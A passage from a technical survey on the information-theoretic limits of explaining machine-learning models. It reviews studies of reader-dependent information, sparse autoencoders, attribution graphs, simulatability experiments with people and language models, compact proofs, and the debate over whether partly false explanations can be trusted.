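Pimentel and Cotterell prove that a reader's gain is at most the true mutual information if the reader's belief before seeing the evidence is at least as accurate as the average of the beliefs the reader would hold after seeing it. A badly misinformed reader does not meet this condition. Someone who thinks a bank approves 1% of applicants, when it approves half, has an average loss of 3.33 bits per decision. Learning the true rate cuts the loss to 1 bit, a gain of 2.33 bits about a decision that contains only 1 bit. Mutual information excludes this correction because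 it is defined for a reader who already knows the true probabilities.

Evidence can also make a reader's predictions worse. Pimentel and Cotterell give the example of a reader who wrongly believes that two independent quantities tend to match. If both are fair coin tosses and the reader expects a match two times in three, seeing one toss raises the reader's average loss when predicting the other from 1 bit to 1.085 bits. Xu and colleagues' measure never shows such harm, because it is calculated for a reader who uses the best predictor in the family.

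### Readers with limited time

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* puts the limit on computing time. It considers every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and picks the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

For the chosen program, the first term is the program's length, which the paper calls epiplexity. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this much time can find in the data. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

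A pseudorandom number generator can stretch a 100-bit seed into a million digits that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. The output's Shannon entropy is only 100 bits, but for an observer with limited time, its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is close to zero.

The paper also measured both quantities on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that turn on or off in steps. A rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to identify one. Language models were trained to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. They quickly learned rule 15, which contained little to learn, and made no progress on rule 30, whose results were effectively random to them. They kept improving on rule 54 as training continued, and its estimated epiplexity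 was high.

The 8-bit name of the rule is a complete explanation for a reader who knows how these automata work, but applying it by hand takes 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates. For rule 54, a reader with little time might do better with a longer description of the patterns that tend to appear. The best explanation for a limited reader can therefore be longer than the shortest exact one, whose length is the Kolmogorov complexity. But the estimates come from training neural networks, and a person might find different patterns.

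### Fitting an explanation to its reader

Readers also differ in what they already know. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning* represents a reader's background with a summary u of the case, such as the reader's own rough prediction. The best explanation e maximizes I(e; ŷ | u), where ŷ is the model's prediction, subject to a limit on how many features it shows.

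The paper works this out for linear models with normally distributed features. Suppose a credit score is 3 × income + 2 × savings + years in the job, where the features are independent and each has a variance of 1. The score has a variance of 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. If an explanation can show only one feature, a reader with no background should see the income, which leaves a variance of 5 and provides ½ log₂(14/5) = 0.74 bits. A loan officer who already knows the income should see the savings instead, which cut the variance from 5 to 1 and provide 1.16 bits.

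The method requires samples of what the reader already thinks, which may be hard to collect. The paper's test predicted pixels in an aerial photograph of Helsinki and used the average of nearby pixels in place of a person's knowledge. The method also relies on ordinary mutual information, so it assumes a reader with a personal background but unlimited powers of inference.

In *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization*, Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues (2020) tailor a model to its user. They measure how uncertain the model's predictions remain once the user's feedback is known, and train the model to balance low uncertainty against low error. The feedback could come from surveys or biophysical measurements.

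### What a written rationale adds

Language models often produce a free-text rationale, a sentence or two of ordinary prose that justifies an answer. A rationale may simply restate the question and answer together. For example, if the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh, the answer might be "refrigerator" and the rationale might be that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, use such an empty restatement, b, as the baseline. They train one evaluator, g′, to predict the answer y from b alone, and another, g, to predict it from b together with the rationale r. The score is the difference in loss:

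REV = −log g′[b](y) + log g[r, b](y)

In tests on commonsense questions, two older measures based on prediction accuracy gave high scores to empty restatements, while REV gave them low scores. But REV can give a high score to a good argument for a wrong answer, so it can't replace a check on accuracy.

*RORA* (2024) criticizes the baseline because it already contains the answer. If g′ gives the right answer a probability of 90% from the restatement alone, even the best rationale can remove only 0.15 bits of loss. REV also concerns only the answer in question, so a high score doesn't show that the rationale would help anyone predict the model's next answer.

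Cope and McBurney (2021), in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, define an explanation's effectiveness as the change in the reader's understanding. Their formula for understanding includes how compactly the reader stores the information and how well the reader can use it, but no algorithm can calculate the formula's value. Another factor is whether the reader reports understanding the model, so someone who can predict it perfectly but denies understanding it scores zero.

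### Can people predict a model from its explanations?

A more practical test is to ask people what a model will do, with and without explanations. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, did this with 200 participants and a simulated AI that sorted wavy curves into two classes. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the curve held a peak or a valley, and a heatmap marked that stretch. For some groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that it covered only part of it. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

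| Share of heatmap in the right place | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was 0.76 standard deviations lower with the 70% heatmap than with the correct one, and 0.87 lower with the 55% heatmap. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even with a perfect heatmap, some participants scored very well while others did little better than chance. They all saw the same kind of heatmap, so the amount of information they could use must have depended heavily on the person.

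*CoAX* (2026) tested 335 people on models that classified incomes, forests and wines. One group saw signed scores, which showed how much each feature affected the decision and in which direction. A second group saw only how important each feature was, and a third saw no explanation. After a short training phase, the first two groups made some predictions with the explanation in view and others without it.

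| Explanation | Incomes | Forests | Wines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shown | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| Signed scores in view | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Signed scores withheld | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Importance in view | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Importance withheld | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |

The high accuracy with signed scores is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because the scores roughly add up to the model's output. Participants could get the decision by adding them, and *CoAX* finds that they did. The rows with explanations withheld are a better test of what people learned about the model. Of the six comparisons between those rows and the group that never saw explanations, only one (importance, for wines) showed a statistically significant gain.

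Bad explanations can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people who trained with uninformative heatmaps were worse at predicting an image classifier's outputs than people who trained without heatmaps.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that written explanations helped people little. They showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. Adding GPT-4's explanation raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. Over 700 questions, that is about 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In the heatmap study, too, participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. People's sense of having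 understood is therefore a poor measure of how much an explanation helped them.

### Language models as readers

Studies with people are expensive, so many researchers use language models as the readers. The largest recent test is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to judge cases such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases and reported the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

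(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. For example, an increase from 80% to 86% is 30% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contained some information about the model itself, not just about the medical or financial question.

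For between 5% and 15% of explanations, all five readers made a wrong prediction. In one such case, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men and gave a preference for not intervening as its reason, but it swerved when the men and women in the scenario swapped places.

The form of an explanation matters a great deal. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a language model predicted how three smaller models would answer a second question about a passage, over 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points:

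| Explanation of the first answer | Gain |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential single token (word or part of a word) | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The fluent version was much less useful than the template, so processing an explanation can destroy usable information as well as create it. But much of the gain from step-by-step reasoning may come from help with the passage itself. Reasoning from one of the models, Llama, raised accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other models' answers.

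*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in tests where a language model predicts a text classifier's output. On several data sets, the language model was right more than 70% of the time without seeing explanations or the classifier's past decisions, mostly by solving the task itself. For one set of biographies, a method that described the class "dentist" by words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" scored exactly as well as one that used "Dentistry" and "teeth".

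Replacing class names with labels such as "Class_1" prevents this shortcut but allows another. An explanation that just named the predicted class then scored best, because it revealed what the labels stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend using such an explanation as a baseline and testing on more of the cases the classifier gets wrong.

The study by Mayne and colleagues is less exposed to the second shortcut because its readers already know the answer being explained. But none of these results can be assumed to hold for people. In their study with 28 volunteers, Hong and Roth also used two language models as readers. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger model, compared with 2 for the people. On the questions that people had answered, a language model matched their predictions only about 60% of the time.

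### How much a person can read and remember

Suzuki and Wang's figure of 4 billion bits for a year of non-stop reading measures the space the text takes up on a computer. English is predictable, and Shannon estimated in 1951 that each letter carries only about 1 bit for a reader who has seen the preceding text. At 238 words a minute and about six characters a word, including spaces, that is roughly 1,400 bits a minute, or 0.75 billion bits a year.

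A reader can therefore take in at most about 7,000 bits in five minutes. An explanation of that length could specify any yes/no model with 12 features, whose table has 4,096 entries, but not every model with 13.

People remember far less than they read. In a 1956 review of memory experiments, the psychologist George Miller reported that people could repeat about nine binary digits (9 bits) after hearing them once, or about five one-syllable words from a list of 1,000 (about 50 bits). Memory seems to be limited mainly by the number of familiar units, which Miller called chunks, and much less by the number of bits. These experiments used digits and words, so they are only a rough guide to explanations of models.

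*CoAX* fitted simulated readers to its participants' answers and found that they used an average of 2.3 to 3.8 features, depending on their strategy. That fits the memory research, but the fitting procedure allowed at most four features, and each case had only five.

An explanation that people must remember should contain only a few units, preferably ones they already know. "Overextended borrower" may be one unit to a loan officer and several to an applicant. The explanation can be longer if readers can keep it in front of them. Few people could memorize a decision tree with 15 internal nodes at a glance, but if the tree is balanced, someone with the diagram needs to answer only four questions about each applicant.

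## Measured losses in explanations of neural network internals

A computer can test an explanation of a network's internal parts without a human reader if the explanation is precise enough to run. Researchers replace part of the network with its simplified explanation, run the network on ordinary inputs, and record how much the output changes. For a language model, they usually record the change in loss. Loss here means log-perplexity, the average over a long text of −log₂ of the probability the model gave to each correct token.

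Suppose a model's loss is 3 bits per token, and swapping in an explanation of one layer raises it to 3.5 bits. To judge whether half a bit is a lot, researchers often compare it with the damage from having no explanation of the layer at all:

share of loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with explanation) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The result depends heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | Baseline loss | Share recovered |
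|---|---|---|
| Replace the layer's output with zeros | 15 bits | 96% |
| Replace it with its average value | 8 bits | 90% |
| Use a much simpler model instead | 5 bits | 75% |

Every row has the same explanation, which does the same damage to the network's performance. The explanation scores highest against zeros because zeros can be unlike anything the later layers received in training, so the network performs very badly when zeros replace the explanation. Any explanation gets a higher score when the network performs worse without it.

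Even a perfect score shows only that the explanation's outputs match the network's. The steps that produce them might still differ, as when one program adds up the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time and another calculates 100 × 101 / 2. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call matching outputs behavioural faithfulness, and reserve the term explanatory faithfulness for explanations whose intermediate steps match the network's as well.

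### What sparse autoencoders leave out

As a language model processes a token, it keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, that each layer reads and adds to. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the list has 768 numbers. Single entries in it rarely mean anything to a person. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a sum of a few features taken from a large dictionary. The version in Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, works as follows:

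1. Subtract a fixed list b from the activations x, then multiply by an encoder matrix. This gives a score for each of the n features in the dictionary.
2. Keep the k highest scores and set the rest to zero.
3. Multiply each remaining score by its feature's own list of numbers, add up the results, and add b back. The sum is the reconstruction x̂.

In symbols,

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

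Training adjusts the matrices and b to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to give it a label, such as "names of cities".

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction avoided 98.2% of the increase in loss caused by replacing them with zeros. The researchers considered this score misleadingly high and also reported that, with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

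Bigger dictionaries reduce the error, but with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their results. It implies that an autoencoder with 16 million features, 128 of them active at a time, leaves about 23% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and that about 18% would remain however many features it had. The 18% floor describes a trend among the autoencoders they trained. It can't hold for an unlimited dictionary, which could give every possible activation its own feature and so make no error.

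Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the unexplained part, x − x̂, in three open models. They found that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of it, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. They call the rest nonlinear error. As dictionaries grew with the number of active features fixed, this error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers and fell slightly in other layers.

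This suggests that wider dictionaries mostly reduce the linear part, which may consist of features that the autoencoder has not yet learned. To test this, Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left slightly more variance unexplained (59%, compared with 54% for the linear part), and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. Both kinds of error harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part is not harmless noise.

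Someone who has only the autoencoder's features still loses the information in the predictable error. Predicting that error with the linear formula requires the complete original activations, which the autoencoder was supposed to make unnecessary.

None of these figures includes the information lost when features are labeled in words. The swap test uses the features' numerical scores, but a person reads a label such as "names of cities". Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" scored highly on a common automated test because the test gave too little weight to false alarms. A reader relying on that explanation would often expect the feature to be active when it wasn't.

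### Graphs with a term for the error

Replacing a single layer tests a small part of an explanation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced many layers at once. Most layers of a language model combine attention, which moves information between tokens, with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token separately. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose sparse features imitate the outputs of all the MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

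In a model with 18 layers, the largest transcoder led to the same top prediction as the original MLPs on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement may be higher on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens. Errors can also build up from layer to layer. If each of 17 replaced layers independently had a 4% chance of changing the top prediction, only about half the predictions would stay the same.

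To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. They use it to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The error terms appear as nodes with outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

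A transcoder with no features would also match the model exactly, because the error terms would contain the whole output of every MLP, so the exact match is not evidence that the features are good. The important measures are how much of the result passes through the error nodes and whether the graph still works when something changes. Suppose an MLP contributes 5 units towards some output and the features account for 3.5, so the error term is 1.5. If a change to the prompt raises the true contribution to 8 but the features' share only to 4, adding the stored error term gives 5.5 instead of 8.

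Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features inside the original model and observing the effects. The effects generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

The graphs lose more information when researchers prune them to make them readable. A complete graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The graphs also don't show why attention moves information from one token to another, because the method freezes the attention patterns.

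### Errors on reworded prompts

An explanation fitted to one prompt may fail on a similar one. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording a sentence. They measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. For a GPT-2 autoencoder, overlap averaged 0.37 across layers when they replaced one word with a synonym, or about 11 shared features out of 20. When a language model rephrased the sentence, overlap fell to 0.13, or about 5 shared features. Overlap was higher for other models, including an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, which scored 0.78 for synonyms and 0.54 for rephrasing.

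Features may change because the model itself processes the new sentence differently, rather than because the explanation is faulty. Replacing one word changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21% of the time. Dictionary synonyms can also change the meaning of a sentence.

Ladner and Althoff therefore measured the gap between the replacement and the model directly. For each layer, they formed the smallest convex region containing the activations produced by rewordings of a sentence. They then used formal verification, which proves a property for every point in a region instead of testing samples, to find a number δ such that no entry of the reconstruction is off by more than δ anywhere in the region.

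In GPT-2, the guaranteed limit on the error was much larger in later layers. The largest errors found also grew, so the increase wasn't only due to a weakness in the proof method. Some of it may reflect scale, because δ is an absolute size and GPT-2's activations tend to be larger in later layers.

When Ladner and Althoff trained a new autoencoder for layer 6 to keep the error small over whole regions, the guaranteed limit on that error fell by about 90%. The autoencoder also used 81% fewer active features, with an average of 13.9. So an explanation with fewer parts can have a smaller worst-case error than one with more, if its training targets that error. But the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20 after rewording. A safety auditor who blocks requests based on the top 20 features could still miss a reworded request.

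### Going back to neurons

Autoencoders became popular because researchers believed individual neurons were too entangled to give short explanations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges that belief. Describing a model in terms of its neurons introduces no reconstruction error, because the neurons are part of the model itself.

Their main test was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The measure m is the difference between the scores the model gives to the two verbs. To test a set of neurons, called a circuit, they set every other neuron to its average value over a set of examples and calculated

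faithfulness = (average m with the circuit − average m with no neurons kept) / (average m of the full model − average m with no neurons kept)

Faithfulness has the same form as the share of loss recovered, with average values as the baseline. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons at each token position.

An MLP first calculates its neurons' activations and then mixes them to produce its output. Earlier work had needed much larger circuits partly because it built them from entries in this output rather than from the activations. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features.

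The score covers only the choice between singular and plural verbs, which carries 1 bit of information if the two are equally common. The average values that replace the other neurons may already indicate that a verb comes next. The attention layers run as usual, so the circuit doesn't need to account for them. Errors can also cancel, because the formula compares averages. If the full model's m is 4 on each of two sentences and the circuit gives 2 and 6, faithfulness is 100% although the circuit is wrong on both.

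A list of 200 neurons also doesn't show what they do. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons with recognizable roles on a question that required the model to identify a city's state and then that state's capital, and adjusting those neurons changed the answer. But for most circuits, someone would still have to label the neurons, and the labels could lose information, as labels for autoencoder features do.

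### Counting the bits in features

Loss measures the damage an explanation does, but not how much a reader has to take in. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, measure the second quantity by imagining that one person sends a network's activations to another. The message has two parts: the decoder, sent once, and the active features for each token. If L₀ features are active out of D, and each score takes B bits, the second part takes at most about

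L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

because the sender has to give each score and say which feature it belongs to. They compare three ways of sending GPT-2's activations. The last row is corrected here:

| What the sender transmits for each token | Bits |
|---|---|
| 65 active features out of 25,000 | 1,405 |
| All 768 activations, at 7 bits each | 5,376 |
| One feature that stands for the entire 128-token text | 2,006 |

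Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row. Naming one of the 50,257¹²⁸ possible texts takes about 1,999 bits, which they multiplied by the 7 bits for the score. Their formula instead adds the two, giving about 2,006 bits. The autoencoder still has the shortest code, but its advantage over the sparsest option is much smaller than they report.

The autoencoder's advantage over the raw activations is also overstated, because it explains only 93% of the variance while the other two codes are treated as lossless, a difference that Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. By rate-distortion theory, an ideal code for 768 numbers that leaves 7% of their variance unexplained needs at most about 1,473 bits. That is close to the autoencoder's 1,405, so most of the apparent saving could come from accepting errors. The better argument for features is that people can interpret them one at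 a time, which an ideal code would not generally allow.

The table also leaves out the decoder. For 25,000 features, the decoder contains 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. This adds 0.15 bits per token when spread over a billion tokens, but more than 15,000 bits per token when spread over 10,000. With one feature for every possible text, the decoder would be impossibly large.

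Description length can help choose the number of features. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on MNIST's handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. When many features were active at once, the scores took up most of the message, and the features were small fragments of digits. When very few were active, the dictionary had to be large, so identifying the right features took a longer message, and the features looked like whole digits copied from the data. Descriptions were shortest between these extremes, where the features resembled pen strokes. These autoencoders worked on the images themselves, so the experiment tests the method of measuring description length, not an explanation of a network.

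The same calculation can show when a dictionary splits features too finely. Suppose features A and B are each active 10% of the time. An autoencoder could use these two features or three: "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average, so optimizing for sparsity favors it. But if A and B are independent, coding two features takes 0.938 bits and coding three takes 0.954. If A and B occur together 9% of the time, the split is worthwhile because coding the three features takes only 0.598 bits.

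The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a related measure called surprise accounting. It adds the length of an explanation, in bits, to the surprise that remains once someone has the explanation. Suppose a credit model approves all of 1,000 test applicants. For someone who expected each decision to be a coin toss, the results carry 1,000 bits of surprise. A 30-bit explanation that makes every approval certain reduces the total to 30 bits. Listing the 1,000 decisions also removes all the surprise, but the list takes 1,000 bits, so the total stays the same. Like the accounts that include every correction and decoder, this measure prevents an explanation from looking short because it omits details the reader must work out.

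### Turning an explanation into a proof

Swap tests measure average damage on a sample of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues use explanations to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy whichever number gets the most attention.

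The simplest proof ignores this explanation and runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. Shorter proofs use the explanation to skip most of that work. One shows that if a model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must be right on a much larger group. Others treat all sufficiently small numbers alike and assume that they interfere as much as any of them could. The table shows the average accuracy that each kind of proof guarantees:

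| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also use a cheap approximation of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The models' true accuracy is 99.9% in every row. Where a figure is lower, the difference is accuracy that the simplified proof can no longer guarantee. Going from the first row to the second cuts the computation the proof requires by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The next step cuts computation by only a further factor of 16 and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points.

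In a swap test, researchers set the unexplained parts to zero or to an average. A proof has to allow for the worst values those parts could take, so it is a stricter test. But the bound it gives also depends on how well the researchers combine the worst cases, so a low bound can come from a weak proof as well as a poor explanation. Suppose one part of a model adds 10 to the right answer's score for small numbers and 0 for large ones, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but a proof that adds the minimum of each part guarantees only 0. Gross and colleagues use a method that first moves the predictable variation from one part into the other, which recovers the 10 in this example. Without it, the guarantee of 70.2% in the table drops to 34.9%.

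Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising way to compare explanations, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. One case involved networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of rearranging five objects. Two earlier teams had proposed incompatible accounts of how these networks work. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, developed a third account that combines elements of both, and tested it as follows:

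1. Use the explanation to build an idealized version of the network.
2. For each input, calculate the margin by which the idealized network favours the right answer.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the input as correct only if the margin is large enough to absorb that difference.

A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program checks the explanation against the network's weights. Proofs based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, and ran three times faster than trying every input. Wu and colleagues couldn't get useful bounds from either earlier account alone. For the other 55%, the weaker results don't show whether the explanation was wrong, incomplete or just hard to turn into a proof.

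MLPs are harder to compress than attention because their neurons respond nonlinearly. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found a short description of one in a network that adds two numbers a and b and keeps the remainder after dividing by 59. The sum of the neurons' outputs approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. For a possible answer c, the exact integral is

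⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where k is one of a few frequencies the network uses. This is largest when c is the right answer. The description also shows how large the error can be, since it depends on how much the curve varies within each rectangle. Yip and colleagues could therefore limit the MLP's error without running it on every pair of numbers, in time proportional to its number of parameters.

In larger networks, errors from small unexplained parts may add up and make a guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with a single layer. The matrix that determines attention in their models is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, but it is a product of several matrices. When they simplified each of these separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than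 the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

For example, if each of 100 layers could enlarge the output by 1% more than it should, the output could reach 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times the right size. If the errors were random and independent, they would mostly cancel, and the total error would typically be about 10%. A proof can't rely on this cancellation without an explanation of why it happens, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists. They suggest that future work might settle for arguments about what typically happens, which would give up the worst-case guarantee.

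## Whether the limits rule out trustworthy explanations

The limits on explanation seem to support a short argument against relying on explanations at all:

1. An explanation that people can use must be short.
2. A short explanation of a complex model is wrong somewhere.
3. Nobody can rely on an explanation that is wrong somewhere.

It would follow that nobody can rely on a usable explanation of a complex model. Suzuki and Wang support the first step of the argument by treating shortness as necessary for understanding. Rudin (2018) defends the other two steps in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin writes that "Explanations must be wrong" because a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model and make the model unnecessary.

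The conclusion does follow from the steps, but each step is true only in a weaker sense than the argument needs.

### Leaving things out and getting them wrong

Rudin points out that a large logical model can still provide a small explanation of each decision. A decision tree with ten yes/no questions per applicant can have 1,024 leaves, too many to take in, but to understand one decision a reader needs only the path to its leaf, which is ten answers long. Every applicant with those ten answers gets the same decision, so the path explains it exactly.

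The claim that short explanations are wrong somewhere runs together two kinds of loss. The complexity gap theorem is about surrogates, which have to give an output for every input. As a surrogate, "approve if income is high and debt is low" wrongly refuses three of the 16 kinds of applicant. The statement "the model approves everyone with high income and low debt" is just as short, and it is true, because it makes no claim about anyone else. Rudin's argument that a faithful explanation would equal the model also assumes that an explanation must be able to replace the model. (True short statements about a large network may be hard to find, and they may cover very few inputs.)

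Even a surrogate may match the model on every input that occurs, as the short rule does for the bank that never accepts applications from minors. But the inputs can change. The Burden of Proof's *The Explainability Trilemma*, a newsletter article on AI assurance, warns that a new group of patients, a new sensor or an attacker could introduce inputs on which the explanation doesn't match the model. It therefore recommends stating which inputs the explanation is meant for and monitoring whether the real inputs stay within that range.

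A related result, Rao's Theorem 3.17, covers data with many features that vary in only a few independent ways. If inputs with 1,000 features really vary in about ten ways, the length of an explanation grows with the 10th power of 1/error instead of the 1,000th. Ignoring constants, an average error of 0.1 then takes about 10¹⁰ stored values instead of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even 10 billion values are far too many for anyone to read. The proof also assumes that every model's output changes gradually, so it doesn't establish this rate for models with sudden jumps.

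A surrogate can also match a model's outputs but calculate them differently, and fidelity doesn't measure that difference. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce the scores of a model that doesn't take race as an input. A defendant who heard "you scored high because you are black" might then learn something false about the calculation, even if the surrogate matched COMPAS in every case. This objection doesn't settle whether the scores are fair.

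### When errors are tolerable

An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that one can trust neither the explanation nor the model. This objection is serious when readers can't tell which 10% is wrong, but sometimes they can. The loan surrogate "approve if A and B" errs only when it predicts a refusal, so a reader who knows this can fully trust its predicted approvals.

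Fleisher (2022) gives a more general reply in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. Fleisher accepts that surrogates such as LIME's linear formulas work differently from the model and sometimes disagree with it, but denies that they therefore provide little understanding. Scientists learn a great deal from models that are false in the same two ways. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as if they didn't interact. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, the pressure it predicts differs from the prediction of the more detailed van der Waals equation by about 0.4% at atmospheric pressure, but by about 25% at 40 times that pressure. The law is still useful because its users know under what conditions it is accurate.

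According to Fleisher, such deliberate falsehoods, called idealizations, can help in several ways, including in LIME. LIME's linear formula is simple enough to follow. Giving a feature zero weight signals that it made no important difference. Looking only at nearby inputs directs attention to small changes, which are the ones a loan applicant is most likely to be able to make. Directing attention can even mean ignoring real causes. For example, one biological model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which makes the long-term benefit of sharing easier to see.

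The comparison shows that a partly false explanation can still help someone understand a model, but not that the errors in any particular explanation are harmless. Fleisher concedes that different methods often give conflicting results about which features mattered, that some can be manipulated, and that successful uses may be rare at present.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood isn't in itself the problem, but wants tests that separate good idealizations from deceptive ones. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, for example, put too much of the blame on farms. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther.

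One of Sullivan's tests requires the explanation to give the model's output for every input. Another, called elimination, requires the decision to stay the same when one removes the features the explanation treats as irrelevant. Either test can be relaxed so that it only has to hold with a certain probability.

The loan surrogate fails the first test because it disagrees with the model on three kinds of applicant. For the elimination test, suppose removing a feature means letting it take any value. The surrogate ignores an applicant's job and default record. It passes for the four kinds of applicant with high income and low debt, because the model approves them regardless of those two features. It fails for the other 12, because a steady job and a clean record would get any of them approved. The surrogate is therefore a good idealization for some applicants and misleading for others.

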